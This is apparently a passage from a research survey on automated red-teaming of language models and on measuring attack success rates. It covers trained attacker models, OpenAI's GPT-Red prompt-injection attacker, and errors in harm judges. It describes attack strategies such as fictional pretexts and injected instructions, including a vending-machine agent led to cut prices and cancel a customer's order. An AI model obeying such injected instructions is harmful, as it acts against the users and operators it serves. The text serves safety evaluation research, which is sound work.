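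*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) varies its attacks using a grid of risk categories, such as criminal planning, and attack styles. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how the software fills the grid. The software chooses a prompt already in the grid and a combination of risk and style, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit. A judge compares the new prompt with the one stored for that combination, and the software keeps the more effective one. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), stores many prompts for each combination and collected 10,418 different prompts against one target, compared with 100 for the original method. Somebody has to define the categories for both methods, so the grid can have the same gaps as any other list of harms.

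Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split red-teaming into choosing goals and writing attacks. They took human attacks from an Anthropic dataset and had a language model turn each into a specific goal, with a criterion for checking whether a response met it. They then trained an attacker model on 5,000 of these goals. It made several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts included in its input. Its reward was the product of scores for success, closeness to an example, difference from earlier attempts and brevity, so high scores on some could not offset a very poor score on another. In one version, the researchers removed the part of each attack's embedding that reflected the goal, so that an attack had to differ in style to count as new.

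The table shows how their attackers did against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts at each goal. Both measures of variety are based on distances between embeddings, and higher numbers mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
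| Curiosity reward, following Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Specific goals, single attempts in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Specific goals, repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Specific goals, repeated attempts, rewarded for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker trained only for success nearly always succeeded, but it rarely varied its attacks. The new methods recovered much of the lost variety with a modest drop in success. Results differed considerably between training runs, most of all for the curiosity reward. The researchers note that the attacks produced with this reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader even where they scored as varied.

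The success rates in the table also come from a moderation filter that flags any kind of unsafe text. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether responses met the specific goal the attacker had been given, the success rate fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for the two trained on repeated attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit text the filter would flag, whatever their assigned goal. Someone who saw only the 86% might wrongly conclude that the attacker could get GPT-4 Turbo to do nearly anything on the list.

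### Attacking goals that were not in the training data

An attacker model would be more useful if testers could give it a new goal in plain language. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues tried to build such a model at the chipmaker Nvidia, as described in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They took goals from garak, a free tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and set some aside for testing. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples and a marking scheme, and suggested approaches. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 36,000 prompts built from this material.

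The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals the researchers had set aside. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals. Part of the gap may come from the judging, because a language model judged attacks on the familiar goals and garak's own detectors judged attacks on the new ones. The rate was zero for some new goals because the automatic rewriting had changed them so much that the attacker was pursuing something the detector did not look for. Still, the gains on new goals were small enough that testers shouldn't assume an attacker that does well on one list of harms will do well on another.

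Successful attacks from the model without reinforcement learning were on average slightly more varied than those from the best models trained with it. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs, but it made training unstable and ruined others.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Two Microsoft studies from 2026 examined the effects of training the target as well as the attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, a target model that learns to resist attacks. The attacker wrote a small group of attacks for each harmful goal, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers rewarded the defender for resisting attacks and for answering harmless questions well, so it could not succeed by refusing everything.

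Training lowered the attack success rate against the defender from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On a collection of attacks that people had shared online, the rate fell less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers think the difference may be due to the narrow range of attacks the attacker used. By the end of training, it nearly always presented the request as part of a work of fiction, so the defender had little practice with other kinds of attack.

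They tried two ways of making the attacker's wording less predictable. One barely changed the variety of the attacks or their success rate. The other raised the embedding measure of variety slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34, and reduced the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, but the attacks still relied on a few similar pretexts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker directly for new strategies.

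Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeated the experiment with a different defender and defined loss of variety in advance. Tava rewarded the attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, only for successful attacks. Each of the 12 rounds included two updates to the attacker and one to the defender. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful goals. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals, then divided the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal by the same average for the untrained attacker.

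After 12 rounds, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the original variety. The decline was not steady, and in two of the runs variety increased at first. Against the original defender, the share of goals achieved at the first attempt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes used a fictional or hypothetical setting, but on average 63% of successes late in training did. The runs differed widely, and at the last update the share was 79% in one and 32% in another.

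Some of the measured loss of variety comes from the attacks growing longer during training, because longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs had kept 68% to 72% of their variety, and the margins of error no longer ruled out a loss smaller than Tava's threshold of a quarter. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which can make a finding look firmer than it is. The loss is still clear in all three runs. The study had no comparison in which the defender stayed fixed, so it cannot show that training the attacker and defender together caused the loss. Perez and colleagues' attacker also became less varied against a chatbot that never changed, which suggests that a reward for success alone is enough to reduce variety.

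### GPT-Red

OpenAI has taken this approach much further. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker model trained with about as much computing power as the company used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest safety training run documented until then.

GPT-Red mainly looks for vulnerability to prompt injection, a different failure from the ones discussed so far. An AI agent is an assistant that acts through tools, for instance by reading email, searching the web or running code. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page that tells it to send the user's private files to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing harmful, and the agent fails by obeying whoever hid the instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the assistant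 and tries to override its developer's instructions. An assistant that resisted every injection might still tell a user how to make a weapon, so success against one problem is weak evidence about the other.

Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, such as researching a question online, and one of several defenders. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak data, and control of one piece of the material, such as a single search result. It can test drafts of its attack on the defender and revise them. Once it submits a final version, automatic checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the goal, the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task, and the training updates both.

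In early experiments with a single defender, attackers again often ended up using a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that using many defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no one attack worked on all of them. When they trained an early version against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others. They judged the final model's attacks to be highly varied after reading examples, but did not report a measure like Tava's.

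### GPT-Red and human testers

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with an older model, GPT-5.1, as the target. GPT-Red had not been trained on any of these scenarios. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, it succeeded in 84% of them and the human testers in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could experiment on the target first. Some of GPT-Red's advantage therefore probably comes from the chance to experiment.

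Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison could not have revealed this ability, because the organizers had already fixed the scenarios and goals, and the humans could only show how well they wrote attacks for them.

GPT-Red can also attack a working product. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, and a simulation to practice on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

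### What it did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and had used attacks from earlier versions in training several previous models. Wallace and colleagues measured the effect in several ways, with very different results:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Failed on 0.05% (version called Sol) |
| Competition scenarios, with GPT-Red attacking afresh | Attack success rate below 4% |
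| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | Resisted all of them, after one correction to the grading |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a field of work kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The lowest failure rate, 0.05%, comes from attacks by the same model that helped train GPT-5.6. The researchers made the test in the last row deliberately hard. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back from training all tasks in which agents write software. Grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of these tests. Even so, a reader who saw only the lowest rate would think much better of the model than one who saw only the last row.

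The result for human attacks is encouraging because people wrote the attacks independently of GPT-Red. But they wrote them in 2025 for earlier models and could not react to the newer model's answers, as in Xu and colleagues' replayed conversations. People attacking GPT-5.6 directly might find other weaknesses.

The improvement is real and does not seem to have come from the model refusing more requests. OpenAI reports that it tested separately for over-refusal and that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected. But the evidence is mostly about injections. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on getting models to answer forbidden requests, on long conversations and on images. For the wider safety testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used human experts, outside testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on one GPU) of automated search for universal jailbreaks,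 which are single attacks that work on many harmful requests.

### What a set of model-written attacks samples

Perez and colleagues' zero-shot questions have a statistical advantage over crowdworkers' attacks because anyone with the same model and prompt can draw more of them from the same source. With 500,000 questions, a standard 95% interval for the rate of flagged replies runs from 3.64% to 3.74%. That interval applies only to the questions Gopher writes after one six-word prompt. The researchers removed duplicates, so a question that Gopher wrote a thousand times counts no more than one it wrote once. The public asks a chatbot different questions in different proportions, which the interval doesn't account for.

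Training can make an attacker model much more successful. In one of Tava's runs, first-attempt success against an unchanged defender rose from 4% to 85%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a model attack GPT-4.1 with single messages before and after they trained the attacker, and its success rate on the same goals rose from 23.3% to 79.1%. They also tested models that had lost the tendency to refuse but had not been trained as attackers, and most of these attacked poorly. A low attack success rate from an automated test therefore means little unless the developer also shows that the attacker is strong, for example by reporting how well it does against other models.

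Perez and colleagues warn that an attacker model has the biases of its training data and will write about some groups and topics much more than others. They advise developers to take small clusters of failures as seriously as large ones, because users may often ask questions that the attacker rarely generates. A harm that the classifier cannot recognize will not appear in the results, and a trained attacker will learn to avoid it because eliciting it brings no reward.

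In the same study, Perez and colleagues had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for a home address. Only one of the chatbot's replies contained text matching their pattern for an address, and the chatbot seemed to have made it up. They concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out real addresses. That is reasonable for questions like these, but all of them came from a single prompt, and Gopher had not been trained to extract such information. A person who already knew part of a real address in the training data might have had more success.

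## How a response is judged harmful and a success rate computed

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge as well as on the attacker and the target model. The same responses can yield very different rates, depending on which judge researchers use and how they count repeated attempts.

### Four kinds of judge

The cheapest judge to run is a program that searches each response for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A widely used list has 37 phrases, among them "never" and "is not". With this list, the program treats dangerous instructions as a refusal if they contain the word "never". It also counts gibberish as a successful attack if none of the phrases appear in it.

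Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated harmful requests into less widely used languages and translated the answers back into English. Its success rate was the highest of the eight (96.0%) when scored by phrase matching, but the lowest (2.7%) when scored by a language model with a detailed rubric. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one target model and found that 31 translated the request without answering it.

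Many researchers judge responses with a safety classifier, often Meta's Llama Guard. Classifiers are fast, but they recognize only the kinds of harm their developers had in mind. OpenAI's moderation filter, for example, has no category for misinformation.

Researchers can also have a general-purpose language model grade each response according to written instructions. In the StrongREJECT rubric, the model labels the response as a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2)/8, which runs from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which counts as a success if the cutoff is 0.5.

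Researchers usually check the other three methods against human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Human raters also disagree with one another, as the 2022 crowdworkers did.

### Eight judges and the same responses

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to find where their definitions of harm came from. Only 5 papers developed their own definition, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that judged the responses, and 23 gave none. To judge responses, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human judges, often in combination.

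The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the most reused dataset in the papers, to attack two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack method, GCG, automatically searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. The first author labeled all 1,040 responses by hand, following a written rule and without seeing the judges' verdicts. Eight judges from the reviewed papers then graded the same responses. In the table, "missed" means the judge rejected a response the human had counted as a success, and a "false alarm" is the reverse.

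| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
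| GPT-4o, rating scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates vary fourfold, from 1.9% to 7.7%. Even a judge whose rate looks right may misjudge individual responses. GPT-4o, given a rating scale but no criteria, found 48 successes, as many as the human did, but 16 of them were false alarms that offset 16 misses.

The HarmBench classifier's labels made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation's labels made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, nearly all of which requested misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that the human did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of those were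 refusals. It receives the response without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the score at which a response counts as harmful. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and counted scores of 3 or more on its five-point scale, the ASR was 4.6%. When they counted only scores of 5, as some of the reviewed papers do, it fell to 1.3%. Moving the cutoff made hardly any difference with a different judge, which scored from 0 to 10, because nearly all of its scores were at the two ends of the scale.

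One person assigned the human labels, and with only 48 successes, changing a few labels would alter the comparison. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between the models was still statistically significant when scored by OpenAI Moderation, but not when scored by the HarmBench classifier. But the judges disagree whether or not the human labels are right, and two judges that contradict each other about the same responses cannot both be measuring the same thing accurately.

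All eight judges easily detected the large difference between GCG and a second attack, in which the researchers altered the models internally to suppress refusals. Every judge rated the second attack far more successful. Small differences between well-defended models are harder to measure, and developers often want to compare such models.

### Complying with a request and producing something harmful

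Some of these disagreements are errors, such as counting a refusal as a successful attack. Others arise because the judges apply different standards, such as whether the model complied with the request or whether the response could do any harm.

In one case, Llama 3 received a request for fake news and wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two treated it as parody. In another, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a sauce recipe. Phrase matching would count that as a successful attack if the response contained no refusal phrase, even though the recipe is harmless.

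Wan and colleagues' written rule combined the two standards. For the most serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it agreed to help and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. For less serious requests, such as those for fake news, the content had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes did not count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges based on 6,642 human labels, used the compliance standard throughout. Its labelers could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would never run.

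Both standards are defensible, but they support different claims. Compliance shows that a safeguard failed, which a developer needs to know to repair it. Determining how much an attacker gains requires checking whether the answer works, and often only a specialist can do that. Wan and colleagues note that a labeler with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

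Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured the effect of these standards on a larger scale. They took five published safety tests, each with its own prompts and judge. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five judges rated every response. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that test's own judge rated 97.4% of responses unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions judge counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the judge with the 12% rate requires specific harmful details.

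Changing the judge moved the models' unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did, with a typical spread of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9. The difference held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result only suggestive because their sample was small. They also changed the judging model and its instructions together, so they cannot say how much each contributed to the difference.

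The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever test the researchers used. Models in the middle moved more, and one that its developers had adapted for finance moved across nine of the thirteen places. The tests ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where harm is harder to define.

### Judges on difficult responses

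*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges do little better than chance on responses from models under attack. The study compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. In tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%.

The way they chose the responses explains part of this. To save money, they asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Every harmless response in the test was therefore one that the first judge had wrongly flagged, and a second judge that made the same mistakes would score about 50%. The result shows that the four judges were bad at telling the first judge's correct detections from its errors, but not that they would do as badly on ordinary responses, most of which are plain refusals. In Wan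 and colleagues' experiment, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses.

When a model rarely fails, its attack success rate (ASR) depends almost entirely on the responses that are difficult to judge. Adding more judges does not reliably fix this. The audit found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### How judge errors change a success rate

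Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors when each goal gets one response:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true probability that an attack succeeds, by the researchers' chosen standard of harm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes. The first term comes from correct detections and the second from false alarms.

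Suppose two models are equally safe, with *a* = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses but makes a different mix of errors on each. On model A, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. On model B, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. Model B looks considerably safer, and testing more prompts would only make researchers more confident in this false difference.

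The table of eight judges contains a real example. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of Llama 2's 22 successes (a TPR of 77%) but only 10 of Llama 3's 26 (38%). Chouldechova and colleagues mention another example from earlier research, in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for compliance but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

False alarms matter most when a model is nearly always safe. If the true rate *a* is 0.01, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.05, the expected ASR is about 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.005, the ASR falls only to about 5.4%, so the improvement is hard to see. A judge that misses most successful attacks can instead make a weak model look safe.

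Researchers who know a judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction from medical statistics, with error rates estimated from a sample labeled by people. It gives the correct answer of 0.5 for both model A, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, and model B, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60.

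Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct another model's result can distort a comparison, though researchers may do it because labeling is expensive. If they used model A's error rates to correct model B's result, they would get (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 0.27, which would widen a false gap of 14 points to 23. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case in which reusing error rates reversed a comparison, making the better model appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler studied judges that assess whether answers to exam questions are correct, but the arithmetic is the same for harm.

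Fiedler advises researchers to compare TPR − FPR across models before sharing a correction, and to be wary of any judge for which this difference is small, because the correction divides by it and so magnifies every error. Passing the comparison is necessary but not sufficient. Models A and B would pass, since the difference is 0.60 for both, but the shared correction would still be wrong.

### One response or hundreds

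In one-shot scoring, researchers sample one response per goal. In best-of-K scoring, they sample K responses and count the goal as achieved if any of them succeeds. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of *p* and the responses are independent, the chance that all K fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup>.

| Elicitation probability | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
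|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | Nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that changes only the sampling settings, such as temperature. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. They gave GCG only one final response per goal. Their attack's ASR was 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and they concluded that their attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a new medical treatment by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three.

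The experiment was repeated with 49 responses per prompt at every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some prompts less likely to succeed and gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never worked. These changes roughly canceled out in the average single-response rate, but the second group became much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

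They then sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and the best-of-50 ASR was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts per goal. The best method reached 0.88, and most stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so their numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new attack should show that the attack beats sending the plain request K times.

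A temperature of 2.0 is far above what most services use, but Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, and the ASR was zero by every judge when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times, the ASR was 50% by the rubric and 100% by phrase matching. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which helps explain the gap between the judges.

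Sampling more responses per goal also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never produces anything harmful but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently of one another, then with 392 responses per goal the model would receive an ASR of about 98% (the table's second row, applied to false alarms). *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports this problem with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after each ASR was multiplied by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. The paper suggests collecting several flagged responses for each goal before concluding that an attack has worked.

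A one-shot ASR cannot show how quickly failures will accumulate over repeated attempts. Imagine two models with a one-shot ASR of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, and the second always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model's ASR is about 63% and the second's is still 1%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this variation between requests to predict the results of larger tests. They fit a curve called a beta distribution to the requests' success probabilities. If the curve fits, the share of goals not achieved after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N<sup>−α</sup>, where α is estimated from the data. With an α of 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the remaining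 goals unachieved. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The estimate holds only for the same requests, attacker, target and judge.

The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another with a single attempt but more successful with 15. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model. The first was ahead by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 responses and the second only one, but it was behind by 50 points when each was allowed at most five. They had also simplified the first attack's search for the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

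Some researchers count an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind and shows that the attack success rate can drop sharply as the required number of successes rises from 1 to 10. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

The right way to compute a success rate depends on the claim it is meant to support. A one-shot rate suits claims about people who ask once and read the answer. Someone determined to misuse an assistant can try repeatedly, and needs only one success if they can recognize a useful answer. A claim about resistance to attackers therefore needs a best-of-K rate, with K based on how many attempts the service would allow such a person.

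"Top-1 ASR" has at least two meanings in published work. Some researchers count a goal as achieved if any attack from a set succeeds on it. Others calculate each attack's success rate across all the goals and report the highest. If one attack works on half the goals and another works on the other half, the first method gives 100% and the second 50%. Rates also tend to be higher when researchers test an attack on the same goals they used to develop it.

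### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

If a test's prompts are harmless, its success rate does not measure how unsafe a model is, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. When sent once without any attack, the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and attributed some of these rates to harmless prompts rather than unsafe models. The adult content category, for example, included requests for tips on using dating apps and a question about how subscription websites work.

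They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials, without naming a candidate or an audience. Llama 3 often responded by asking for details or giving generic advice, and it refused the one prompt that clearly called for a violation. Chu and colleagues, however, had reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban.

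Categories of harm are also hard to compare because nobody has made their prompts equally difficult. A model may do worse on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult content prompts are milder. The comparison would be meaningful if the prompts in both categories came from a representative sample of what users ask.

Prompts can also be too easy to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard of 81 models. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, including one taken from the Anthropic crowdworkers' attacks, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every item, so the scores hardly distinguished the models.

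The fourth set, HarmBench, was harder, but its 400 prompts test several things at once. A quarter of them ask for copyrighted text. A model that fails all 100 of those and nothing else would get the same score as one that fails only 100 requests about cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons. Stewart and colleagues found that a statistical model with separate tendencies to refuse direct requests, requests with a long context and requests for copyrighted text predicted which models passed which items better than one with a single tendency to refuse. A single HarmBench score can therefore hide large differences between models.

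*Intent Laundering* (2026) concludes that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench do not faithfully represent real adversarial behavior. Researchers have built several other tests from these two prompt lists, so the same weakness may affect many published success rates.

### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each estimate must be reasonably accurate. Running the same procedure on two models does not guarantee either condition. The judge may make different mistakes on each model, or a developer may have trained one of them on the test prompts. Sometimes the procedures need to differ. For example, a fair test of an assistant in English and French needs the same definition of harm but different prompts, and perhaps different judges.

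A reported ASR should therefore state:

- which harmful goals the researchers tested, where they came from, and whether somebody checked that answering them would do harm or break a stated policy;
- which version of the model or product they attacked, with its filters and sampling settings;
- what the attacker knew and could do, and whether the researchers developed the attack on the same goals;
- how many responses they sampled for each goal, how they chose among them, and what counted as achieving the goal;
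- what they meant by harm, including whether compliance was enough;
- which judge they used, with its version, full instructions and cutoff, and how often it missed successes and raised false alarms on each target's responses.

The number of goals and a margin of error belong there too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would add the tests and judges researchers considered but did not use, because a developer who can choose among several may pick the ones that give the most flattering results. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting a comparison under more than one judge to check whether the conclusion holds.

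If researchers save every response, others can do many of these checks later by grading the same text with a new judge or recalculating the rate for a smaller K. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell from published papers and code how an ASR had been calculated, and they had to run their own experiments because the data saved from earlier ones lacked enough detail.

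## Harm rates across model sizes and training methods since 2022

A more capable model may be harder to misuse because it is better at recognizing what a request is for and at following its developer's rules. But it can also provide more dangerous information and follow disguised requests that would confuse a weaker model. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study did not settle whether larger models are harder to misuse, since larger RLHF models got better scores from the preference model but not from the workers.

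### Six hundred pairs of attackers and targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the ability of the attacker as well as the target. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models with 29 targets, ranging from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. They measured ability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Most assistants refuse to help with red-teaming, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse.

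Each attacker pursued the first 50 harmful goals in HarmBench, using four published methods that imitate human testers. A goal counted as achieved if any of up to 25 attempts drew a response that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful. The researchers kept the most successful method for each attacker-target pair. They gave every target the same safety instructions, originally written for Llama 2, and with these the targets rarely complied with plain requests.

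An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success correlated most strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology, and less with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion, though they note that a multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasion directly.

Attacks succeeded less often against targets with higher exam scores. The success rate fell gradually until a target's score was about as high as the strongest attacker's 62%, and steeply after that. A curve of this shape explained 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83) after the researchers excluded four models that did not fit.

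They then modeled success as a function of the gap between attacker and target:

logit(ASR) = *k* × [logit(*A*) − logit(*T*)] + *b*

Here *A* and *T* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The equation gives an S-shaped curve, with attack success near 100% when the attacker is far more capable than the target and near zero when it is far less capable. The constants *k* and *b* set the curve's steepness and position. Panfilov and colleagues fitted them separately for each target, so a target with stronger safeguards could have a different curve.

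The curve for one family of open models, Qwen2.5, closely predicted results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, which were not used to fit it. However, all of these targets were more capable than every attacker, so this test covers only the lower part of the curve.

The study used the HarmBench classifier to judge all responses, so its results are consistent but subject to that classifier's errors. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the same classifier missed far more successful attacks on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. If it also tends to miss harm in the answers of more capable models, the real decline is less steep than the measured one.

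### Four early Llama models

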